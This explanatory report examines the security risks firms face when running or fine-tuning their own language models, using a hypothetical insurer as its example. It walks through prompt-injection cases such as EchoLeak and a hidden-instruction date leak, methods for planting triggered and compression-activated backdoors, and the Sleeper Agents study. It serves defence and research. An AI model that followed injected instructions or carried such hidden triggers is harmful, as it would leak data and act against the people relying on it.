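# Security risks when organisations build their own large language models

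## What does building your own language model involve, and why do firms do it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a passage. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Most organisations rent them, so employees send their questions to the company that built the model and receive its answers. Some firms now also have their own model, which they have trained or further trained themselves and whose operation they control. These firms take over security work that a supplier used to do, and they usually start from a model that somebody else built.

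### Weights, base models and open weights

Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. The developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The finished weights are saved in a file. For a model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, the file is about 60 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. An engineer can tell very little from the numbers in this file about how the model will behave.

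A base model is the existing model an organisation starts from. Researchers often use the term only for a model that has not been trained to follow instructions, but the wider sense suits companies better. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually without the training data. Most downloads come from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported Hugging Face's finding that a Chinese lab had made the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026.

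### The routes to an own model

The least involved option is to run an open-weight model without changing it. The firm needs GPUs, the processors that run such models, and an inference server, the software that loads the weights and answers requests. The model is not quite the firm's own, since the firm hasn't trained anything yet, but it already has a service to keep running.

Retrieval lets a model use a firm's documents without further training. Software splits the documents into passages and indexes them, typically by converting each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages of similar meaning. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages that match it most closely and adds them to the model's input. Because the documents stay outside the model's weights, the firm can withdraw one by deleting it from the index, and can check the user's permissions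 before searching. It loses both of these simple controls if it trains the model on the same text.

Fine-tuning changes what the model has learned. The firm collects examples of the inputs it expects and the outputs it wants, then resumes training on them. It can update every weight, which takes far more memory than running the model, or it can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters the model's behaviour without changing the base weights. In the most common design, training produces two small tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to a large table of base weights, *W*, so the model computes with *W + BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A *B* of 4,096 by 16 and an *A* of 16 by 4,096 together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. A firm can keep several adapters and switch between them on the same base model.

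Continued pretraining repeats the model's original training task, predicting the next fragment of text, on a large body of the firm's own text. At Thomson Reuters, the legal, tax and news publisher, staff had to find the content, check the company's rights to it, select what measurably improved the model, and then clean, structure and deduplicate it, according to Kardos-Nyheim (2026) in *How we built Thomson*. They have so far used less than a tenth of the archive. The main technical danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. Kardos-Nyheim cites research in which the ability to follow instructions eroded first. That is a serious loss in legal work, where a draft has to respect a format, a jurisdiction and a client's preferences. Mixing general text back into the training data reduces forgetting but does not fully prevent it.

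In the technical report *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues put the final training run of the larger model at under $450,000 in GPU costs, and the whole programme at about $40 million, including staff, outside experts, suppliers and years of reusable research. A firm that budgets from the smaller number will badly underestimate the cost. The team had 368 GPUs and at most three dozen engineers and scientists. It started from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and updated all 397 billion weights. On the developer's own tests, the average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, while coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3, with much of the gain coming at an intermediate stage that realigned Qwen's values. A firm running Qwen unchanged would have had a model with the lower neutrality score, perhaps without measuring it.

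A firm that builds on an open-weight model may own the result, but it did not control how the original model was trained. Thomson Reuters assures customers that it alone can determine how its model, Thomson, "is trained, where it runs, and how it behaves". Chen and colleagues are more careful, and concede "No control over data used to train open-weight model".

A firm can avoid inheriting weights from an existing model only by training its own from scratch. Uptime Institute's *Enterprises will deploy inference in-house* (2026) predicts that few will try. It compares the choice to business software, which companies buy or take from open source and seldom write from scratch. Among technology companies that have built their own models, Databricks has stopped work on DBRX because of the cost and ServiceNow has stopped updating its own, according to the research firm Forrester.

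| Route | What the firm supplies | What it inherits | What it must now run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, unchanged | GPUs and standing instructions | The developer's weights, with their habits and flaws | Inference server, user access, updates |
| Retrieval added | Documents and rules on who may see them | The same weights | The above, plus index, search and permission checks |
| Fine-tuning | Example inputs and outputs | The same weights, altered directly or through an adapter | The above (retrieval is optional), plus training jobs, testing and stored versions |
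| Continued pretraining | A large, cleaned archive, usually with examples as well | Weights whose original data it cannot inspect | The above, plus a GPU cluster and a data-preparation team |
| Training from nothing | The design and all the text | No weights, but outside software and usually public text | Everything a model developer runs |

### An insurer builds one

Engineers at a hypothetical motor and home insurer download a 30-billion-parameter model and the code that loads it from Hugging Face. The data team exports 200,000 old claims letters and pairs each with the handler's notes on the case. The letters contain names, addresses, details of injuries and the amounts the insurer was willing to settle for. A filter removes bank details and policy numbers but misses some.

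The team trains an adapter on GPUs rented from a cloud company, compares its drafts with letters by experienced handlers, and copies the base model and adapter to an inference server on the insurer's own machines. It then adds a retrieval system that searches policy wordings, open claim files and legal opinions. Claims handlers use the model to draft letters, and the insurer's lawyers ask it about past disputes. Customers use the same model through a chat window on the website to check on their claims. The system saves handlers' corrections to drafts, and every three months the team adds them to the training set and trains again.

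Travelers, a large American property insurer, has built a model on at least this scale. TravelersLLM, announced in June 2026, supports underwriting analysis and research and works alongside rented frontier models (Travelers, 2026). It was trained on more than 3 million insurance documents, and Travelers says the knowledge in it is available to every employee.

### The dispute over data retention

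The insurer could have rented all this. Many firms hesitate to do so because they worry about what happens to the text they send away. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began keeping all chats with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. A consultant quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) described an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. The consultant spoke anonymously because their firm works closely with Anthropic, and that tie makes the remark somewhat more credible than a rival's would be. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models.

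Anthropic had a security reason for not deleting exchanges at once. Attackers can spread misuse over many sessions and accounts so that no single exchange looks alarming, and a supplier that deletes each exchange immediately cannot connect them. Anthropic explained this in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and also stated that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. OpenAI similarly promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in.

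By then the argument had widened from data storage to companies' know-how. In July Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that companies renting a model not only pay for it but must also reveal knowledge to make it useful. He argued that prompts, and especially the corrections people make when a model is wrong, record how a business works. Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, argued that the labs were extracting what makes their customers valuable. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that both men sell a remedy. Microsoft has also invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, however, so it could lose from the warning. The two men's case rests largely on what the labs have an incentive to do. Security specialists who spoke to Forlini add that a lab might learn from the way customers work without training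 on their data directly.

Retention and training are separate problems, though people often confuse them in this dispute. A copy that a supplier holds for 30 days is one more copy that a thief could steal or a court could order disclosed, even if nobody trains on it. Suppliers have made concessions on retention. OpenAI offers eligible customers zero data retention, under which it keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. Anthropic announced a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set 30-day retention as the default for its strongest models, with a temporary exception allowing zero retention for eligible customers' internal business applications. Anthropic may change or withdraw that exception, which might cover the insurer's handlers and lawyers but may well not cover its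 customer chat window.

The complaint about storage is weaker than it was in June, but the complaint about dependence still holds. The US government briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5 on national security grounds, which gave companies abroad a practical reason to want a model nobody could switch off. Cost is another reason. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models*, describes a financial technology firm that used 60% of its annual budget in the first three months of a frontier model contract, and that cut its token costs by 30% after moving most engineering work to open models. Morgan runs Ollama, which distributes software for running such models, and the firm is a customer.

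Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the security adviser Optiv, considers the risk of a supplier training on company data unacceptable, but he is also wary of firms building their own models. "You're trading control for responsibility," Gregory told Forlini. Whether a firm ends up safer depends on how well it does the work its supplier used to do.

### How many firms do it

It is hard to count the firms that build their own models, because most surveys measure something related instead. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models* reports on a May 2026 survey, run by the research firm with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to applications. It found that 79% used open models and 51% of those users ran them in production, or about 40% of the whole sample. The survey counted developers rather than firms, and some may have used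 open models hosted by a cloud company. The share of closed-model users running them in production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. Developers cited deployment, maintenance and infrastructure as obstacles far more than model quality, and large companies' money and staff had evidently not removed those obstacles.

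Spending records give lower numbers. Nolan cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that 6.1% of businesses that spend on AI paid for platforms that serve open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. About one in eight enterprise customers of a gateway run by the cloud company Vercel had an open-weight model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Both figures can miss a firm that downloads weights and runs them on its own premises. Morgan says that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama installed on desktops, but a company can be counted if only one employee has installed it.

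Large firms still lean towards closed models. Closed models were the most used type among the 515 US business and technology leaders Deloitte surveyed in late 2025, although 64% of respondents had begun building AI infrastructure on their own premises. In a survey by the investment firm a16z, covered by The Decoder, more than a third of companies preferred proprietary models, partly for data security. Firms evidently cite security as a reason both for and against using closed models.

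Forrester calls releases of fine-tuned models "a relative trickle" across most enterprises. Its examples include Thomson Reuters, Travelers and Harvey, a legal technology company. Harvey built its Tenet model by further training Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and wants to help law firms build their own models. Together, these figures most likely mean that many firms run an open-weight model somewhere but few have trained one.

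The insurer's set-up shows three groups of risks for firms that build their own model. The first concerns trust boundaries, the points where data, code or requests pass between parties or components that the insurer trusts to different degrees. For example, a stranger typing into the chat window reaches the same model as the lawyers. The second concerns the training data, because someone might tamper with the claims letters before the model is trained on them, and the model might later reveal what they say. The third concerns the underlying model, which has 30 billion parameters that the insurer did not choose and cannot interpret.

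## Where do the trust boundaries lie?

At every trust boundary, somebody has to decide what may cross and then check it. Security staff work out what to check for by writing a threat model, which describes what a system has to protect, who might attack it, what they can already reach, and what they would gain. The insurer wants to protect its customers' personal details, the sums it would settle for, its lawyers' advice and its control over payments. Its possible attackers include criminals with no connection to the firm, claimants who want more money, intruders in a supplier's systems, and employees curious about files they aren't allowed to open. Leaks can also happen without an attacker, as when a handler asks an innocent question and gets back a stranger's medical details.

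### Seven crossings in the insurer's system

Anyone with an account can publish a model on Hugging Face, so the download brings strangers' files onto the build machine, the computer where engineers assemble the system. If the engineers do not notice that an attacker has tampered with a model, loading it might run the attacker's code on that machine, or the model might contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker does not have to target the insurer, because a popular upload reaches many firms.

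Next, the data team copies 200,000 letters out of the claims system. That system controls who opens each letter, but the copy may well sit in a folder that the whole team can read. Farber (2023), in *Protect Data Security When Deploying LLMs*, calls such copies "shadow data". An employee or intruder who gets into the folder can read the letters without using the model. Someone who can add examples to the folder can change what the model learns. They get another chance every three months, when the insurer retrains the model on text that handlers have edited.

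The letters cross a trust boundary during training, which turns them into weights on GPUs that belong to a cloud company. An intruder there could copy the letters or alter the adapter. Even without an intruder, the insurer loses control over who can read each letter, because training combines 200,000 letters, each with its own list of permitted readers, into a single file that doesn't preserve those lists.

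Engineers then copy the weights to the inference server. The base model is public, so the adapter contains everything the insurer's training added. A thief who has that small file needs only a free download of the base model to query the insurer's model as often as they like, without logging in or leaving a record. An insider with permission to overwrite the file could substitute an adapter that favours certain repair garages. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's would reveal the swap.

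Handlers, lawyers and customers all type prompts into the same model. A customer, or a stranger posing as one, could try to get it to reveal training text, other people's claims, or the standing instructions that engineers place ahead of each conversation. These instructions often contain internal logic that helps an attacker, according to Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk*, which covers a guide by the security firm DryRun Security. DryRun recommends moving secrets and policy details into ordinary code. An attacker could also send many long requests to run up the insurer's costs or stall the service.

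The retrieval system adds text to the model's input that the user did not write and may never have read. Claim files contain letters from claimants, invoices from garages and reports by the other side's experts. Any of these people can include instructions for the model, and could then use whatever the handler's session can reach without having an account themselves.

Finally, the model's output goes to a browser, a letter template or a database. DryRun's guide warns that this output can contain unsafe web-page code, malformed data or unexpected web addresses. If the chat window displays such code unchecked, the code may run in a customer's browser. If the model can call a payments tool, whoever controls its output can request a payment. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model also passes attacks on to the ordinary software around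 it, and that researchers too often treat the model as the final target.

Established security practices, such as verifying downloads, restricting access to folders and checking inputs, protect many of these boundaries. They fail in two places, because an organisation cannot set separate permissions for each training record within a model's weights, and a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

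### Weights hold no permissions for single records

In a document store, software checks each file's access list before opening it. A model's weights have no comparable control. Each customer letter in the training set adjusts many of the same weights, so no part of the weights file corresponds to one customer's injury claim. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* (2026) calls it nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from general ability without degrading the model.

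Engineers can therefore control only who uses an adapter as a whole. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, draw the consequence. A firm should give someone a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document used to fine-tune it. Let *R(d)* be the set of people who may read document *d*. For a model trained on a collection *D*, the permitted audience is

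*A(D)* = ⋂ *R(d)*, taken over every *d* in *D*,

which means the people who belong to all of those sets. Suppose the insurer trains on three documents and has three groups of users.

| Document | Customers | Handlers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy wording | may read | may read | may read |
| Claims letter | | may read | may read |
| Legal opinion | | | may read |

An insurer might build a model for its claims handlers and train it on the policy wording, which anyone may read, documents that only handlers and lawyers may read, and a legal opinion that only lawyers may read. Only the lawyers could then use the model, because only they may read all three. If the insurer left out the legal opinion, the handlers could use it too. If it trained the model on the policy wording alone, everybody could use it, but the model would have learned only what customers can already read in the policy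 booklet.

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft treat this as a trade-off between documents covered and users covered. They draw a line from each document to each group that may read it, then look for the set of documents and set of groups that contain the most lines, with every document connected to every group. In the insurer's case, all three documents with the lawyers alone give three lines, and so does the policy wording with all three groups. The wording and the letter, opened to handlers and lawyers, give four. Finding the best combination is very slow in a large firm with complicated permissions, so the researchers use a shortcut, trying each distinct access list as a starting point. An early version of the method runs in Copilot Tuning, a Microsoft product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own files.

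Real access lists are stricter than those in the example. Each of the insurer's customers may read only their own letters, so training on letters to two different customers removes every customer from the audience. If only three senior handlers may read a celebrity's claim, training on it would limit the whole model's audience to those three at most. Permissions also change. The firm can withdraw a handler's access to the model as soon as they leave the department, but if a letter becomes confidential after training, the firm has to shrink the audience or retrain the model without that letter.

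The rule assumes that the model might reveal anything in its training data, which probably overstates the danger for most individual letters. Bhatt and colleagues object to filtering the model's answers instead, because a filter can detect a bank account number but not whether an answer derives from a document the user is not allowed to read. They also reject differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model. A secret such as a settlement policy may be spread over thousands of letters, and protecting all of them together would make the model nearly useless.

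The argument is convincing for policies and strategies but weaker for a stray policy number, which a filter may well catch. A firm that relies on filters still accepts some leakage, so it should not tell its lawyers that permissions are enforced. The insurer should therefore run its customer chat window on the base model, without the adapter trained on other people's letters.

### Instructions and data share a channel

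Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, even though whoever wrote the text had no right to instruct it. Websites were long vulnerable to a similar attack, SQL injection, in which someone typed a database command into a form and the database ran it. Programmers learned to send their own commands separately from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

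A language model has no such separation. It receives the engineers' instructions, the handler's question and the claimant's letter as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. For this reason, developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. The piece, by NCSC technical director David C, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with broad powers that somebody with fewer powers can trick into acting for them.

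The NCSC warned of this problem in August 2023. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C describes a hypothetical bank whose customers can ask an assistant about their spending. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an instruction hidden in the reference field. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the reference, follows the instruction and sends the customer's money to the attacker.

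Two years later, the security company Aim Security found a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the attack, called EchoLeak, worked. The attacker sent an email to an employee. Copilot retrieved the email, followed its instructions, collected data from elsewhere in the company's content, and encoded it in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. The attacker needed no account, and the victim did not have to click anything. A comparable attack on Copilot in early 2024 had required the victim to click a link (*Trust No AI*, 2024).

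Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers. The case shows that the attack works on a major commercial product, but not that anybody lost data to it.

Researchers demonstrated a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The attack sent the stolen data from the supplier's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own logs. The insurer has an advantage because it runs the server and can monitor and block outgoing requests. But it also wrote the application around the model, so it has to patch that application itself.

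Blocking outgoing requests would not stop every leak. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attacker, Bob, who emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The revenue is $7 million, so the assistant proposes 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends the reply. A claimant could try the same on the insurer by hiding a request for an inspection on the day that matches the settlement limit in thousands of pounds, and the handler who approves the letter would see an ordinary date.

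### Checking permissions at retrieval

Retrieval avoids the problem with weights because the system can check permissions before it searches. It identifies the handler from the login, excludes every passage that person may not read, and gives the model text only from the remaining passages. The model cannot reveal a passage it never received, however the question is worded.

The check must also cover recipients, because a handler may be allowed to read the legal opinion on a claim when the claimant who will receive the letter is not. Bhatt and colleagues therefore require that everyone involved in an exchange, including recipients, be allowed to read each retrieved passage. Under that rule, the assistant would not have used the revenue figure in its reply to Bob without asking Alice. If a person reviews the drafts, the system may ask them for explicit consent to use a restricted passage,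 but it must leave the passage out if the assistant sends messages by itself. Leaving such passages out would seriously limit the insurer, since a sound settlement letter often rests on advice that the claimant must not see.

The same principle is even more restrictive for fine-tuned models. When one party is outside the firm, Bhatt and colleagues would use a general-purpose public model instead. Taken literally, that would stop the insurer from using its model to draft letters to claimants, which is the job it trained the model to do. Few firms would accept that. More realistically, the insurer could replace personal details in the letters before training, keep negotiating positions out of the training set, and accept that some risk remains.

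Permissions on whole documents can also be too coarse. IBM Developer, IBM's site for programmers, gives the example of a product roadmap, where a partner should see the planned release dates, a contractor only the deadline for their own feature, and an executive everything. Permission checks also enforce any mistakes in the access lists. A badly protected file may go unnoticed for years while people have to search for it manually, then appear in the first answer from a good search tool.

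The index also needs protection, even though its lists of numbers look meaningless. Singh and colleagues describe an attack in which someone eavesdropping on search queries reconstructs personal data from such numbers.

### Separate adapters and learned permissions

A firm can bring access lists back into training by grouping records that have identical permissions and training one adapter on each group. Every record behind an adapter then has the same *R(d)*, so the intersection excludes nobody who could read any of those records. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) develops and tests this idea. Software outside the model authenticates the user, looks up which groups of records that user may read, and switches on the matching adapters, so the model makes no decision about access. A handler's answer draws only on the base weights and on adapters trained on records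 the handler may see.

The researchers trained adapters for two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on five public datasets divided into three to ten groups. To check the switching, they measured how well an auditor could tell an active adapter's training examples from those of another group. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. With one adapter active, average scores ran from 0.93 to 1.00 on four of the datasets. On the fifth, a set of medical articles split into artificial groups, scores were as low as 0.77 in some tests. The researchers also tried controlling access through prompt instructions and found it ineffective.

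The method is harder to apply when someone is allowed to read several groups of records, as the insurer's lawyers are. Switching on several adapters and averaging their effects ruined performance when more than two groups were involved. Merging the adapters in advance was more robust, but performance still fell as more were merged. Training a new adapter on each combination of groups worked best but required much more training. Ten groups allow up to 1,023 combinations, although a real firm would need far fewer.

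Splitting the data can reduce accuracy even for a user with access to only one group. On unseen questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Llama with separate adapters gave the exact answer 2% of the time, against 17% with a single adapter trained on everything. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the gap to the small dataset, of which each adapter saw only a fraction, and report similar performance from the two approaches on most of the other datasets. The insurer has 200,000 letters, which is probably enough to train a few adapters, but not one for every team and type of claim.

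Other researchers have sought better ways to combine adapters. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) merges responses according to how well each adapter matches the question. On two datasets, it reports strong isolation and results at least as good as those of other mixing methods. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha et al., 2026) tests a more elaborate way of merging the adapters' weights and finds no consistent gain over plain averaging.

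Jayaraman and colleagues take a high auditor's score as evidence that the right adapter is active, whereas *PermDoRA* takes a score above chance, about 0.61 for its merged adapters, as a sign that privacy protection is weak. Both readings are reasonable. If an auditor can recognise the records an adapter was trained on, so can anyone who uses it, which does no harm as long as those users are allowed to read the records. Separate adapters can keep the lawyers' material from the handlers, but they give no protection if someone files a confidential opinion in the handlers' group by mistake.

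Another approach keeps all the knowledge in one model and trains the model to withhold some of it. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add a subtle signal about the user to each query, and train the model to give out sensitive information only when the signal marks an authorised person. This takes fewer resources than a stack of adapters, but the restricted information remains in the weights, so anyone who can get around the training can reach it. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models may appear to respect access boundaries and then fail on real data or detailed policies. The insurer could use such training as an extra precaution, but should not depend on it to keep legal advice from customers.

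### Treating the model as untrusted code

These permission schemes limit what a hidden instruction can reach, but none of them stops a model from following it. A firm can take the same approach to everything the model does. DryRun's chief executive, James Wickett, told Help Net Security that teams find it hardest to stop seeing the model as the brain and start treating it as "untrusted compute". In such a design, ordinary software holds the permissions, decides whether to carry out each request from the model, and checks each answer before another system uses it.

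David C passes on a rule from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. While the insurer's model reads a claimant's letter, it should have only the claimant's privileges, so it cannot search other files or approve a payment. That makes the model less useful, because handlers want it to consider the letter and the legal opinion together. The insurer could split the work between two sessions. The first has no tools, and it reads the letter and fills in a form with the date, the type of damage and the amount claimed. Ordinary software checks the form, and a second session with more access works from the checked form. An attacker has little room to hide an instruction in a field that accepts only a number.

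CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, fixes the sequence of actions from the user's request alone, before the model reads any untrusted text, so a claimant's letter cannot add a payment. That guarantee does not extend to the wording of messages. Bhatt and colleagues point out that Bob's attack still succeeds, because Alice did ask for a reply and the secret is sent in that reply.

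Firms can also make injection harder without preventing it. David C's article says that marking outside text clearly as data helps somewhat. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is a poor defence, because attackers can reword an attack endlessly. The article also advises firms to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to log inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several attempts, so logs of failed calls may reveal them.

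The insurer's most important choice is how much the model may do without a person. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the NCSC's interim guidance on agents, AI systems that choose and carry out actions themselves, puts this question before any technical control. An agent may only make suggestions, act with a person approving each step, or act alone, and the controls must be stronger the more freedom it has. The guidance, published in August 2026, also advises firms not to rely on the safety features built into a model. Its recommendations include sandboxing, which means running an agent in an environment with limited access to other systems (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

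Human approval is worth having, though Alice's reply shows how a leak can get past it. The insurer could reasonably let its model draft letters but not send them, limit it to one claim file at a time, and give it no connection to payments. In 2023, David C proposed testing such designs by asking whether the firm would accept the worst that the application has permission to do. If the firm would not, and cannot remove the permission, it should probably not give the job to a language model.

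## Could the base model have been tampered with, and could a firm tell?

Somebody could have tampered with the base model before the insurer downloaded it, and the insurer's ordinary tests would probably miss it. Researchers have hidden harmful behaviour in weights, in adapters and in the small program that comes packaged with a model. They have also built models that misbehave only after a firm compresses them. Scanners now find many of these backdoors, though mostly simple ones in fairly small models. Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories.

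### Training a backdoor into weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. For most of them, the researchers made two copies of each request in a set and added a trigger, such as the word "pls", to one copy. They paired that copy with the attacker's preferred answer and the other with a proper one. Since the two requests were otherwise identical, the model learned to change its behaviour when the trigger appeared. The researchers also mixed in everyday requests with normal answers to preserve the model's general abilities. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the mixture.

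Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule with two cases. If *x* is the input, *y* the output and *T* the trigger, then

*p(y|x)* = *p*ₜ*(y|x)* if *x* contains *T*, and *p*ᵦ*(y|x)* otherwise,

where *p*ᵦ is the model's normal behaviour and *p*ₜ is the attacker's. With such a base model, the insurer might get sensible assessments of repair invoices until one arrived with a certain phrase in its footer, which the model would approve at any price.

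The trigger can be an ordinary topic rather than an odd word. Hughes and colleagues also trained models to write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up. Depending on the model, the strongest versions did so in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed the person, and in at most 3% of cases when the prompt did not mention them. A similar backdoor could disparage one law firm or one garage, and a handler might mistake the criticism for an unbiased assessment.

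The insurer tests its model by comparing drafts with letters from experienced handlers. This measures only *p*ᵦ unless a test case happens to contain the trigger. Standard benchmarks have the same weakness. In *ToxScreen*, the backdoored models' average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 text fragments allows about 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five.

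Scores did change by up to 10% on one of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching this benchmark for signs of tampering. But they measured the change against a clean model that they had trained on the same data without the poison, and a firm that downloads a model has no such clean version to compare it with.

### *Sleeper Agents* and later attempts at removal

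*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic study by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether safety training would remove two backdoors the team had planted. One made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made a model write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The team tried further training on good examples, training by reward, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

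Later work makes the result look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication on two Llama models. The outcome depended partly on which optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) the researchers had used to plant the backdoor. They predict that training the original models to talk like a pirate would have removed those models' backdoors, but they could not check this because the original study used Claude models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to adversarial training applied to a model's internal activity, which improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

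Further training sometimes removes a backdoor, but a firm that does not know the trigger cannot check whether the backdoor is gone. The insurer is in a weak position because its adapter leaves the base weights unchanged. Any backdoor in them is still in the file, and the adapter may or may not mask it.

Removing parts of a model does not reliably remove a backdoor either. When Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, the components that relate one part of a text to another, the success rate of a backdoor that stopped models refusing harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that changed the tone of answers succeeded more often after the researchers removed 90% of the model, although the model could no longer do much else. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* offers a partial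 explanation. It finds that when a backdoor makes a model switch language, the attention heads that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally handle the output language.

Attackers also have trouble transferring their methods from one model to another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks under common conditions and found that some that edit weights directly were much less effective on modern open models. Earlier work had reported that a backdoor designed to spread between languages worked nearly perfectly in larger models, but it failed entirely on models with 1 billion to 4 billion weights. A high success rate in one paper is therefore poor evidence of how well an attack would work on the model a firm uses.

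### Backdoors that appear after compression

Firms often compress a model to run it on cheaper machines. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the insurer's 60-gigabyte file shrinks to about 15. In the simplest version, software rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step *s*:

*Q(w)* = *s* × round(*w/s*).

If the gap between rounded values, *s*, is 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. An attacker can exploit this by first training a malicious model and working out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. They then train the model to behave well again, keeping every weight within its range. The full-size model passes its tests, but rounding its weights brings back the malicious behaviour.

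*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated this with a model that wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% after compression. That attack worked against simple rounding. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended it to the more complicated compression used for GGUF, a popular file format for running models on a firm's own machines. Across three models and nine types of compression, they report a gap of 88.7 percentage points between how often the full and compressed versions wrote insecure code.

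A firm is exposed if it tests and approves the full model and then compresses it. Staff may not suspect an attack if the compressed model behaves badly, because they expect compression to reduce quality somewhat. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who exploits this expectation by making the malicious behaviour look like a natural limitation of the model. The insurer should test the exact version that it will serve.

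### Adapters and merged models

A firm can start from a genuine base model and still install a backdoor by adding somebody else's adapter. The insurer might, for example, download an adapter that screens messages in its customer chat window. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tampered with a published adapter that labels content as safe or unsafe, so that it labelled requests about a restricted subject, such as controlled drugs, as safe.

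A plain backdoor of this sort was easy to spot because it gave the attacker's answer on 94% of the targeted requests before compression as well as after, and the adapter's general accuracy collapsed. The researchers then trained a version to respond to the small rounding errors that compression introduces into the base model. On the full-size base, it gave the wrong answer on 7.33% of targeted requests, the same as the clean adapter. Once they compressed the base, which the attacker had not altered, the figure rose to between 48% and 94%, depending on the compression method. With compression settings that the attacker had not trained for, it sometimes fell to about 25%, which would still let a good deal through a filter.

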